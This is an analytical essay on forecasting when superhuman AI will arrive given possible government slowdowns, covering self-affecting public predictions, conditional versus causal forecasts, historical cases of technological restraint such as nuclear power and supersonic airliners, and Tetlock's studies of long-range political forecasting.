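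Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. They asked whether a public prediction could change events and still come true. Herbert Simon asked the same question that year about election forecasts, which may draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. All three concluded that a correct public prediction exists as long as the outcome responds continuously to the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

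The proof uses a square with the published probability along the bottom and the resulting probability up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The line that shows how the outcome responds to the forecast must start on or above the diagonal and end on or below it. If the line has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere, and publishing the probability at that point leaves the forecast correct.

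Here is an example. Its numbers, like all those in the examples below, are invented. Suppose superhuman AI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and that the chance of a slowdown equals the published probability, *p*. Then:

chance by 2030 = *p* × 0.1 + (1 − *p*) × 0.8 = 0.8 − 0.7*p*

A forecaster who ignores the effect of publication will announce an 80% chance of superhuman AI by 2030. That announcement makes a slowdown 80% likely, which lowers the chance to 24%. If the forecaster then announces 24%, governments become less likely to slow development, and the chance rises to 63%. Only a forecast of about 47% matches the chance that results from publishing it.

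A forecaster who starts at 80% and keeps correcting the figure will get 24%, 63%, 36%, 55%, 42% and 51%, gradually approaching 47%, where the forecast matches the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) proved a general result of this kind in an earlier paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, their term for prediction that influences its own target. They studied companies that repeatedly retrain a predictive system on data that its own predictions have altered, as when a bank charges risky borrowers more, which makes them more likely to default. Retraining converges if the outcomes are not too sensitive to the predictions and the measure of error is well behaved. In the AI example, a change in the forecast moves the outcome by only 0.7 times as much, so each correction is smaller than the last.

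If governments are more sensitive, correction can fail even though a consistent forecast exists. Suppose they never slow down when the published chance is below 30%, always do when it is above 60%, and become steadily more likely to do so in between. A forecast of 45% is then consistent. But a forecaster who starts at 46% and keeps correcting will move to 43%, 50%, 32%, 75% and 10%, and then alternate between 80% and 10% forever. To find the 45% forecast, the forecaster would have to calculate it directly.

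To make that calculation, the forecaster must know how people will react, including how far they will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. In the original example, if governments take the forecast half as seriously, so that the chance of a slowdown is half of *p*, the consistent forecast rises from 47% to 59%. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions". This conclusion helps little with AI, because the reaction of governments is one of the hardest things to know.

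Later work found more limits. Jordan's *On the predictability of economic events* (1980) found that in markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well-behaved. According to *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023), a forecaster who knows exactly how a policymaker will react can allow for the reaction and remain unbiased, but one who doesn't know can reduce the expected error by accepting some bias, because the forecast also affects how unpredictable the outcome is. Readers would then not get the forecaster's best estimate, even though the forecaster was trying to be accurate.

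### When no forecast is consistent

If governments were certain to slow down once the published probability reached 50%, and never did so below that, no published number could be right. With a forecast of 50% or more, the chance of arrival would be 10%, and with any lower forecast it would be 80%. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which an event is certain to happen if the forecast is below one half and certain not to happen otherwise. A forecaster who kept correcting the forecast would then alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

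*Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that some critics think the 1954 theorem rarely applies because it assumes continuous reactions, which they consider unlike real social behaviour. Legislation seems to support their view, since a law either passes or fails.

The objection is weaker when the forecast is a probability, because forecasters seldom know where a government's threshold lies. Suppose a forecaster thinks that every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely. Publishing 30% then has a 30% chance of reaching the threshold. The chance of a slowdown again equals *p*, and 47% is again consistent. The government still reacts abruptly at its threshold, but because the forecaster doesn't know where that is, the forecaster's estimate of the chance of a slowdown rises smoothly with *p*. An official who knew that the threshold was 60% would disagree with the published 47%,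 since it would not trigger a slowdown, and would privately put the chance of superhuman AI by mid-century at 80%.

A government could create the paradox by promising to act when a published forecast reached a stated level. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments instead tie their plans to observable indicators, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks. Publishing a forecast has little direct effect on whether AI can complete such projects, so forecasters could predict when a plan would take effect without triggering it.

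A forecaster can also get around the jump by choosing forecasts partly at random. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that such a forecaster can be right on average however abruptly people react, and can learn to do so efficiently from experience. In the example with a 50% threshold, the forecaster would publish a number just under 50% four times in seven and exactly 50% the other three times. Superhuman AI would then arrive by 2030 in 80% of the first group of cases and 10% of the second, for an average of 50%, which matches the forecasts.

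Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can be useless. Here the forecaster always publishes about 50%, although the true chance after publication is always either 80% or 10%. In Perdomo's own example, a forecast of this type is almost as inaccurate as any forecast could be. A forecaster who announced that the event would not happen would do far better, because the announcement would cut its chance to 1%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this "steering" and contrast it with learning about the world as it is. Being right on average over many attempts is also little help to someone who must act on a single random forecast about superhuman AI, which can arrive for the first time only once.

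### Forecasts that come true because people believe them

A high forecast could also make superhuman AI more likely, because a government that believes its rivals are about to build it may decide to race them. Suppose governments are certain to agree on a slowdown if the published chance is below 50%, because they think they have time to negotiate, and certain to race otherwise. If the chance of superhuman AI by mid-century is 10% with a slowdown and 80% with a race, then either number would be accurate if published. Evidence about technology could not show which forecast was correct, because the forecaster's choice between them would determine whether governments slowed down or raced.

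Palacio-Vera explains the difference by dividing people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect others to do. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a public prediction can be correct even when no correct private prediction is possible. A government that would join a slowdown only if others did is a tracker, so a credible forecast that the others will join could help bring about an agreement. Moore's law may have come true partly because chipmakers treated it as a target.

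When several forecasts are self-consistent, a forecaster who is rewarded for accuracy may prefer one that makes the outcome easy to predict, whatever its other effects. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) examines methods that remove this preference, but with these methods the choice of forecast can depend on arbitrary factors, such as where the process started. It also finds that a prediction market will end up close to a self-consistent forecast if each trader has little influence. This is some reason to trust a large market over a single famous forecaster when publishing a forecast can affect the outcome.

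So far, publication probably matters much less than in these examples. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because forecasts do not show how a decision would change the outcome. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 20% plus a tenth of *p*, the published probability of superhuman AI by 2030. The actual probability is then 0.66 − 0.07*p*. A forecaster who overlooked the effect of publication would announce 66%, but the figure that remains correct after publication is about 62%. Forecasters who assume the same policy differ by far more than four percentage points.

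Forecasters can avoid most of the problem by publishing a separate figure for each policy. The 80% and 10% in the example stay the same however governments respond, unless publication also changes something else, such as investment in AI. Forecasters have to allow for the reaction only when they estimate the chance of a slowdown, and even then it may be predictable. Grofman (1974) argued in *Rational choice models and self-fulfilling and self-defeating prophecies* that if people maximise expected utility, their actions remain predictable in terms of probability.

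### Predicting one's own decision

Another difficulty arises when the person reading the forecast is also the one making the decision. Some philosophers hold that "deliberation crowds out prediction". Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, separates two versions. In the weak version, people choosing between options cannot be certain which they will choose. In the strong version, they cannot assign the options any probabilities at all. If the strong version is right, a president deciding whether to sign a treaty cannot sensibly say there is a 30% chance of signing it.

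Wolfgang Spohn defended the strong version by treating a probability as a willingness to bet at certain odds. Rabinowicz illustrates Spohn's argument with a person who prefers option B to option A, but would switch to A for a gain of more than 4. A bet on A that costs 10 and pays 15 offers a gain of 5, so the person takes it and does A. A bet that costs 4 and pays 6 has the same odds but offers a gain of only 2, so the person declines. Because the decision depends on the size of the gain rather than the odds, there are no odds at which the person would call a bet on A fair, and so the person has no probability for A.

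Isaac Levi reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If a president prefers to sign, and someone offers the president a bet that pays $100 for signing, the president could accept the bet at any price up to $100 and then sign. The fair price is therefore $100, which corresponds to a probability of 100%. But if signing is certain, refusing is not a real possibility, and the president has nothing to decide. Levi concludes that people who want to use principles of rational choice to reject bad options should not assign probabilities to their options.

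Rabinowicz thinks both arguments fail. Spohn's argument requires the person to be certain of doing A after betting on it, and the weak version of the thesis rules out that certainty. Levi's argument shows only that the president would accept buying the bet and signing together, not that the president would buy the bet alone. A president with doubts about signing would not pay $100 for a bet that could return at most $100. Similarly, a motorist stuck behind a slow vehicle may be happy to swerve and accelerate, but will not accelerate if there is some doubt about swerving.

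Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that the package is exactly what a person in control of the choice faces. He agreed that someone who considers the bet alone may assign probabilities, but argued that such a person is no longer deliberating. He claimed that probabilities for one's own options are a "useless epiphenomenon" for someone deliberating, and denied having claimed that they are contradictory in themselves.

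Philosophers still dispute the thesis. Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects it and suggests many uses for such probabilities. *Levi on causal decision theory and the possibility of predicting one's own actions* (2002) argues that Levi relied on a flawed way of measuring belief. Liu and Price defend a version of the thesis based on the special access people have to their own minds, and Vavova (2016), in *Deliberation and prediction*, thinks Hájek overlooked the best version.

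Forecasters do not need to wait for this debate to be settled, because even Levi allows people to predict what others will choose and what they themselves will choose later. An analyst outside government can therefore give odds on a slowdown. A senator can too, by predicting how colleagues will vote or, in 2026, predicting their own vote in 2029. Levi rules out only predictions people make about a choice they are currently making. Climate researchers have had a related dispute about whether to give probabilities to scenarios that depend on policy.

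*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) claims that if a person is free to choose, even an outside observer with full information about the person and the situation will not always be able to predict the choice, and that this holds even if the person does not choose at random. A clear example would be someone who reads the prediction and does the opposite, much like the governments with a 50% threshold. But the claim still allows for choices to be usually predictable, and an observer who cannot be certain can still give odds.

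Rabinowicz and Levi also agree that a decision-maker can use the probability of each consequence given each option. A president weighing a treaty can therefore use a separate forecast for each choice, without assigning a probability to signing it.

### Forecasts "given a slowdown"

A forecast for each policy option can still mislead a decision-maker about that option's effects. If governments adopt a slowdown, one likely reason is that AI was already advancing fast. A forecast "given a slowdown" therefore describes a world where AI is probably moving faster than average. Similarly, hospital patients are sicker on average than other people because people go to hospital when they are ill, not because hospitals make them ill.

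Statisticians separate what we should expect on learning that something has happened from what would result if someone made it happen. Perdomo and colleagues use the second idea, treating the release of a predictive system as an intervention and asking what outcomes it would produce. Anyone choosing a policy needs to do the same. In this example, nobody yet knows whether AI is advancing fast or slowly:

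| | AI is advancing fast | AI is advancing slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the case | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of a slowdown | 60% | 20% |
| Superhuman AI by 2035 without a slowdown | 95% | 40% |
| Superhuman AI by 2035 with a slowdown | 40% | 10% |

A slowdown makes superhuman AI by 2035 less likely by 55 percentage points if AI is advancing fast and by 30 if it is advancing slowly, or 42.5 on average. But three-quarters of all slowdowns happen where AI is advancing fast, so the chance of superhuman AI by 2035 is 32.5% given a slowdown and about 58% given no slowdown. Anyone who estimated the effect by comparing these two figures would underestimate it, at about 26 points.

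In the extreme case, governments slow down whenever AI is advancing fast and never otherwise. The forecasts with and without a slowdown are then both 40%, so the slowdown seems to have no effect, even though it cuts the chance of superhuman AI by mid-century from 95% to 40% whenever governments use it.

A simple comparison of worlds with and without a slowdown agreement can also exaggerate what the agreement achieved. Governments that trust one another may be more likely to agree on a slowdown and less likely to race without one. If so, progress in the worlds with an agreement would have been slower anyway.

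Forecasters can reduce the problem by giving separate figures for fast and slow technical progress, as in the table. They can also ask what would happen if governments adopted a slowdown on a fixed date for reasons unrelated to the pace of AI. Either method gives a legislature a better estimate of what its vote would change.

An investor who only wants to know when superhuman AI will arrive should use the ordinary conditional figures, 32.5% with a slowdown and 58% without one. Given a 40% chance of a slowdown, their weighted average is 48%, which is the correct overall forecast. The figures that measure the effect of a slowdown, 25% and 67.5%, would give 50.5%, because they leave out the fact that slowdowns are more likely when superhuman AI would otherwise arrive sooner.

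### How much the choice of policy matters by 2050

Political uncertainty affects forecasts for some dates much more than others. The chance of superhuman AI by 2030 was given earlier as 80% without a slowdown and 10% with one. Suppose that by 2050 the chance is 97% without a slowdown and 85% with a temporary one, but only 20% with a lasting ban. The table combines these figures for two probabilities that governments act.

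| Forecast | 20% chance of action | 60% chance of action |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 66% | 38% |
| By 2050, if the action is a temporary slowdown | 95% | 90% |
| By 2050, if the action is a lasting ban | 82% | 51% |

Raising the chance of a temporary slowdown from 20% to 60% lowers the 2030 forecast by 28 percentage points but the 2050 forecast by only about five. The drop always equals the increase in the policy's probability multiplied by the gap between the forecasts with and without the policy. For a temporary slowdown, that gap is 70 points in 2030 but only 12 in 2050, because most of the delayed projects have finished by then. With a lasting ban, the 2050 gap is 77 points, so the politics matter as much for 2050 as for 2030.

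How long a restriction would last therefore matters more to a forecast of superhuman AI by mid-century than whether governments will adopt one. Even a small chance of a lasting ban lowers the forecast. With a 50% chance of a temporary slowdown and a 10% chance of a lasting ban, the forecast probability of superhuman AI by 2050 is 83%, compared with 90% if a temporary slowdown has a 60% chance and a lasting ban has none.

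A forecast that depends little on policy may still be very uncertain. The 97% figure assumes that the technology will almost certainly work by 2050 if nobody stops it, and many of the experts who answered the surveys would disagree. If the chance of arrival by 2050 were 60% without a temporary slowdown and 50% with one, instead of 97% and 85%, raising the chance of a slowdown from 20% to 60% would lower the forecast only from 58% to 54%, and nearly all the remaining uncertainty would be about the technology.

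The smaller the gap between the branches, the less a forecast can undermine itself. If the chance of a temporary slowdown equals the published probability, announcing 97% for 2050 lowers the actual chance only to 85%, while announcing 80% for 2030 lowers it to 24%. Under the 50% threshold, a published forecast of 85% for 2050 would be correct, because it would trigger the slowdown and the chance with a slowdown is 85%. If governments responded with a lasting ban instead, the chance would drop to 20%, and again no published number could be correct.

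## Technologies whose course policy changed, and how well political choices are predicted

Political decisions have held back some technologies that experts thought inevitable, and people who doubt AI timelines often cite these cases. High costs or weak demand usually contributed too. The decisions more often limited a technology's spread than stopped anyone from building the first example.

### Nuclear reactors

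In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) forecast that the country would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, or roughly a thousand large reactors at about one gigawatt each. Gielecki and Hewlett (1994), in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, reported an actual capacity of 99 gigawatts from about 110 reactors, and this hardly changed in the rest of the decade. The low end of the forecast was about eight times the actual capacity.

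The AEC had some grounds for confidence. Utilities ordered an average of 23 reactors a year between 1965 and 1973, and the AEC had repeatedly raised its forecasts. But the law made it both the promoter and the regulator of nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974. Much of the boom also relied on extrapolation from smaller plants. Holl, Anders and Buck (1986), in *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*, note that by 1967 utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, when the largest operating plant they cite produced 255.

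By the end of 1982, utilities had cancelled 100 reactors, or 45% of the capacity they had ordered. The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) lists the reasons they gave, and many cancellations had more than one.

| Reason | Reactors cancelled |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | About 50 |
| Difficulty raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37 |
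| Other sources of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused permission | 6 |

No utility blamed regulation alone. Companies may not give their true reasons, but the General Accounting Office's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) also listed slower growth in demand first.

Cancellations explain only a small part of the AEC's error. If utilities had finished every reactor they ordered, they would have had 246 gigawatts, 30% of the AEC's lowest figure. They never ordered most of the reactors the AEC expected. Orders fell from 41 in 1973 to four in 1975 and stopped after 1978, the year before the accident at Three Mile Island, which people often blame for the industry's decline.

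Demand for electricity explains much more. Until 1972 utilities expected peak demand to grow by about 7% a year. The Arab oil embargo of 1973 then raised fuel prices and slowed the economy, and by 1981 the utilities' regional forecasts had fallen to between 1.8% and 4.2%. From 1972 to 2000, growth of 7% a year multiplies demand by 6.6, but growth of 3% multiplies it only by 2.3, so the country needs less than a quarter as much new capacity. If nuclear power's share of the new capacity had stayed the same, slower growth alone would have cut the AEC's 825 gigawatts to about 190.

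The rest of the shortfall is harder to divide between policy and cost. In 1971 a court ordered the AEC to consider all the environmental effects of a reactor before licensing it, which contributed to a large backlog. After Three Mile Island, regulators issued no operating licences for ten months. AI Impacts, in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), claims that safety oversight raised the cost of building a US reactor tenfold. If that is even partly right, policy caused some of the cancellations that utilities blamed on cost. But regulators were often responding to real faults. In 1971, for example, the AEC learned that emergency cooling systems might not work as designed.

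Utilities also cancelled 39 fossil-fuel plants, which together had a fifth as much capacity as the cancelled reactors. Weak demand affected both kinds of plant, so nuclear power must have had other problems too. Reactors were risky to finance because they were slow and expensive to build, and regulation added to both the time and the expense.

Policy also supported nuclear power. In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents, and after the embargo a government plan called for reactors to supply more than half of US generating capacity by the twenty-first century. In 1993 they generated 21% of the country's electricity. Customers needed less power than expected, and the official target did not make up for that.

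### Supersonic airliners

In 1961 the manufacturer Douglas published a design for an airliner that would fly at three times the speed of sound. According to the aviation history site AirVectors, Douglas said the plane could be flying by 1970 and forecast a market for hundreds. The date was about right for supersonic airliners, since the Anglo-French Concorde first broke the sound barrier in October 1969. But the market forecast was badly wrong, as Britain and France built only 20 Concordes, of which 14 entered airline service.

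In 1971 Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner, with a Senate vote of 51 to 46, according to Gizmodo's history of the project. In 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil supersonic flight over US land because of the noise. In *Make America Boom Again*, Dourado and Hammond (2016) argue for replacing the ban with a noise standard. Congress told the FAA in 2018 to develop standards for sonic booms, and in June 2025 President Trump ordered it to repeal the ban.

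The ban removed many of the best routes, including New York to Los Angeles. In 1980 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment still thought a market of 300 to 500 aircraft was possible, even though noise limits would confine them to long routes over water (*Prospects for Future Long-Range Aircraft*). Yet Concorde could fly at full speed over the Atlantic, and only the national airlines of Britain and France bought it. It carried about 100 passengers and burned a lot of fuel. Boeing cancelled its supersonic airliner as soon as public money ran out, two years before the ban, so it evidently did not expect to profit by paying for development itself.

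Policy therefore weakened an already weak business. It may also have prevented a recovery, because manufacturers had little reason to develop quieter aircraft that they could not sell for flights over land. The Senate vote shows how hard such decisions can be to forecast. If three senators had changed sides, the Senate would have voted to continue the funding, although the House of Representatives had voted to end it.

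### Moore's law

Moore's law is the best-known success in long-range technology forecasting. In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chipmaker Fairchild, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade. In 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to two years. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's H100 AI chip had 80 billion in 2022. That is 25 doublings in 51 years, almost exactly Moore's revised rate.

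Chipmakers organised themselves to meet the forecast. In the early 1990s the American industry began to publish a roadmap, which later became international and continued until 2016. It set out what each part of the industry had to achieve, and by when, to keep progress on schedule. A company that made lenses for printing circuits could then plan for new chips years in advance.

The US government also helped. It bought many of the earliest chips for missiles and spacecraft, and from 1987 it paid about half the cost of Sematech, a research group that chipmakers formed to compete with Japan. For most of this period, both policy and profit encouraged progress in chips. Moore's law is good evidence that a technical trend can last for half a century under those conditions. As with the trend in Kurzweil's chart, governments never jointly tried to stop it.

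### Human cloning and nuclear weapons

Human reproductive cloning is a common example of lasting restraint. After Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, many people expected a human clone within years. In 2001 two fertility doctors, Severino Antinori and Panayiotis Zavos, said they planned to produce one within about two years. The company Clonaid claimed in December 2002 that it had succeeded, but never offered proof. Nobody has since shown that a cloned human exists.

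Dozens of countries have banned the practice. In 2005 the United Nations General Assembly voted 84 to 34 for a non-binding declaration calling for a ban. But the United States has no federal law against the practice, so a global ban cannot be the explanation.

Technical difficulty and weak demand also held human cloning back. Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts, and scientists did not clone monkeys by the same method until 2018. Few doctors would risk that many failures in women, even where the law allowed it, and most people who want children have other ways to have them. Cloning offers little profit and no military advantage, so it is a poor guide to superhuman AI, which may offer both.

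Nuclear weapons are a harder test, because many governments wanted them. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, contrast President Kennedy's 1963 projection of 25 or more nuclear-armed states with the nine that existed in 2023. Germany, Japan and South Korea all had the money and skills to build a bomb. Cost and demand explain much less here than with reactors or airliners. Most of the difference came from political choices, including treaties, allies' promises of protection, sanctions and sometimes force. Kennedy was also arguing for a nuclear test ban treaty, so his projection may have helped prevent the spread it described.

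Limits on nuclear weapons are the best precedent for a slowdown in AI, but restraint did not delay the first weapon. The United States built it in 1945, and most efforts to limit such weapons came afterwards. Reactors and supersonic airliners also existed before policy turned against them. Human cloning is the only one of these technologies that restraint may have stopped before the first example. If AI followed the pattern of nuclear weapons, restraint would not delay the first superhuman AI, but governments would then limit how many countries had it.

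### Collected cases of restraint

AI Impacts has looked for restraint more systematically. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, has three cases that it has investigated, including nuclear power, and eleven that it considers only plausible, such as airships and genetically modified crops.

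Another example is geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. AI Impacts estimates that this could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost one-thousandth as large. Climate scientists and campaigners have nevertheless prevented even small experiments. Opponents cite the lack of evidence that it is safe, but nobody can gather that evidence without experiments.

The third case is human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. AI Impacts thinks such trials could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives. Companies did not run one until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

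AI Impacts concludes from these cases that social norms can restrain a valuable technology, especially when enforceable rules support them. Regulators have reason to be cautious, because the public blames them for disasters but gives them little credit for the benefits of what they approve. Limits on use can also slow development. Nuclear reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them until about 1970, when opposition began to reduce the number of new plants, giving the industry fewer chances to learn.

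Scientists have the most influence while a field is young, but their restraint can end abruptly. After the editor of a leading climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years.

Matthijs Maas, a researcher in AI governance, gives a broader list of about 160 candidates in *Paths Untaken* (2022), though he says many need much more investigation. They include nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet, and a bomb that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some are delays that nobody intended, such as when English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

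Both collections show that people sometimes give up or delay a promising technology, but they cannot show how often, because they select cases by their outcome. If Maas's 160 cases came from 320 technologies that faced serious opposition, the rate of restraint would be 50%, but if they came from 16,000, it would be 1%. Nobody has counted the technologies that people tried and failed to stop.

Maas argues that a different bias may lead people to underestimate restraint, because the weapons governments built are famous while the plans they dropped are often obscure or secret. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Both points are reasonable, but the collections are missing unknown numbers of cases where restraint succeeded and where it failed, and these gaps cannot be assumed to cancel out. The collections therefore give forecasters no rate they could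 use as the probability of an AI slowdown.

The reasons for restraint are often uncertain as well. Maas says that electric cars lost out to petrol cars in the early twentieth century because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. Poor batteries are at least as likely an explanation. AI Impacts calls a similar doubt the biggest reason to question its own cases. Geoengineering might be worth trillions to the world, but no company could collect most of that money, so the temptation to pursue it may have been quite small.

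### The value of AI

The usual argument against these precedents is that AI is too useful to give up. Garrison Lovely, a journalist who rejects the argument, summarises it in his newsletter Obsolete. It includes Kurzweil's worry that less responsible people would continue the work.

Maas accepts that AI lacks most of the features that made restraint easier in the past. Countries and companies have tended to drop technologies that took a long time to develop without earning money, belonged to a single institution, or were unpopular with the public. AI already earns money at each stage of development and has many developers. It also shares few of the features that helped governments agree to ban certain weapons.

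AI Impacts adds that an inspector can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, but may struggle to tell whether a data centre is training a powerful AI system or updating a search engine. It also says that the harm from most past technologies grew with the number in use, but if one AI system could endanger the whole world, a policy that stopped nine projects out of ten could still fail completely.

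Supporters of restraint can reply by pointing to nuclear weapons. Few technologies have had greater military value, yet governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 weapons programmes that Maas says they started or considered. Governments weigh a technology's danger as well as its power. Frontier AI also depends on large facilities and specialised chips, and AI Impacts expects the lessons of nuclear power to apply better to AI if that remains true.

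The reply shows that great value does not make a technology inevitable, but it does not show that the leading powers would hold back. Many of the countries that gave up nuclear weapons had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and the leading powers kept their own. A slowdown in AI would require restraint from the leaders themselves. The closest precedents are the agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited weapons that both already had, or gave up ones they thought would make war more likely. Whether the leading governments come to see superhuman AI as something to limit or give up depends partly on whether they believe they could control it.

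### Expert Political Judgment

If a slowdown is possible but far from certain, a forecaster needs some way to estimate its chance. Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the best-known test of political forecasting. From the 1980s to 2003, 284 people whose work involved analysing politics or economics gave more than 80,000 probability estimates, which Tetlock then compared with what happened. On many questions, they estimated the chances that something would stay about the same, increase or decrease.

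Specialists were hardly more accurate in their own field than experts from other fields. The experts also had trouble beating a simple rule that predicts each type of event will happen as often as it did in the past, including on questions about changes of leader and policy. Forecasters who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory.

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that reviewers often exaggerated these results. The book did not show that experts were no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. Accuracy fell as the time to the event increased, but nearly all the questions covered one to five years, so the book did not show that forecasts beyond five years are useless.

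### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people for much longer forecasts, which he could not fully score until 2022. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the chance that various countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters answered similar questions and estimated the chance that countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. Tetlock and colleagues counted forecasters as experts if they worked on the subject.

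They scored each forecast with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that happened would score (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25.

On nuclear weapons, the experts averaged 0.034 and the others 0.057. The experts also beat a rule that used the true frequency of such events, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, the experts averaged 0.097 and the others 0.092, which was not a significant difference.

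The table gives some of the average 25-year forecasts for nuclear weapons, with the 1988 and 1997 answers combined.

| Country | Experts | Others | Became a declared nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 75% | 54% | Yes |
| North Korea | 72% | 52% | Yes |
| Pakistan | 71% | 51% | Yes |
| Iran | 52% | 46% | No |
| Iraq | 37% | 49% | No |
| Saudi Arabia | 6% | 14% | No |
| Japan | 5% | 10% | No |

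The experts gave higher probabilities to the three countries that did acquire weapons and, apart from Iran, lower ones to those that did not. When a country that became a nuclear power is paired with one that did not, the experts' 25-year forecasts rank the two correctly 97% of the time, and the others' forecasts do so 89% of the time. At five years the figures were 98% and 93%, so the experts lost almost no accuracy over the longer period. On borders, accuracy by the same measure fell from 86% at five years to 75% at 25.

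Tetlock and colleagues' 2024 article discusses why forecasting nuclear proliferation differs from forecasting border changes. The political scientist Daniel Treisman suggested that expertise helps most when events have regular causes that aren't obvious to everyone. A country needs certain materials and skills to build a bomb, and its leaders must want one enough to accept the consequences. Borders change for many reasons, and someone who understands Quebec may know little about Eritrea.

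Another commentator, Etel Solingen, proposed that non-experts assumed a country with dangerous neighbours and enough money would build a bomb, and that they paid too little attention to domestic politics and sanctions. The forecasts for Saudi Arabia and Japan fit that explanation. People who expect every capable country to race for superhuman AI may be making the same mistake.

The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. Only 15 of the people who forecast nuclear weapons were experts on them. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country, and 65% of their answers were zero. The researchers also chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, so the results would probably have been worse on harder questions. Still, the study is direct evidence against the claim that nobody can forecast political choices decades ahead.

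### Forecasting an AI slowdown

A slowdown in AI, like the spread of nuclear weapons, depends on a few governments, on equipment that outsiders can partly track, and on motives that experts can study. So a specialist may judge well which countries could enforce a limit and which would resist one. But the timing may depend on an election, an accident or a close vote, much as border changes depend on local events. Forecasts of how governments generally lean therefore deserve more trust than forecasts of the year they will act.

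The rule that experts struggled to beat helps little here, because no treaty has yet stopped frontier AI development. The past frequency is zero, and a forecaster who relied on it would give a slowdown no chance. Tetlock and colleagues had the same problem when they asked about nuclear war. In 1997, experts on nuclear weapons put the chance of a nuclear war by 2022 at 11%, and the other participants put it at 18%. The experts scored better because no war occurred, but if one had, they would have scored worse and seemed complacent.

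A single outcome will be equally weak evidence of who understood the politics of AI. Suppose the 19% that Swift Centre forecasters gave for a pacing delay of a year or more is exactly right. Someone who says 19% can expect a Brier score of about 0.15, while someone who says zero can expect 0.19. Researchers would need many similar questions to distinguish the two forecasters, and this event can be scored only once. Questions about smaller decisions, such as whether a legislature will pass a particular bill, can provide more evidence as long as skill at predicting them carries over to a major treaty.

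There is little evidence so far on how well AI policy can be forecast. The AI Futures Project reviewed its own scenario, *AI 2027*, and found it less accurate about Chinese policy than about technology, but one scenario is a very small sample. Long-range forecasts are also hard to learn from because most arguments about them rely on a few famous successes or failures, as Open Philanthropy notes in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*. The AEC's forecast of a thousand reactors and Moore's law are both famous cases, and neither shows how accurate a typical forecast was.

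Forecasters can at least avoid one common error. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening each year, and the years are independent, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

An event with a constant 5% chance each year, starting in 2027, has a 19% chance of happening by the end of 2030 and a 71% chance by the end of 2050. Most of Tetlock's forecasters who gave at least a 10% chance for the first five years raised their estimates for longer periods by less than a constant yearly chance implies. People who forecast AI policy may do the same, and so underestimate the chance that governments will act before mid-century.

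The formula has limits when applied to AI. The yearly chance could rise after a serious accident or fall as companies gain political influence, and a slowdown that begins after superhuman AI arrives cannot delay it. The 71% is only the chance that a slowdown starts, not an estimate of how long it would last. The ban on supersonic flight over US land lasted more than fifty years, which few people could have predicted in 1973.

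## Scenarios that branch on policy

Past technologies don't give forecasters a base rate they can use as the probability of an AI slowdown. Some researchers set that probability aside and write scenarios, which are consistent stories about the future that would follow from each policy choice. Scenarios describe how an outcome could come about without estimating how likely it is.

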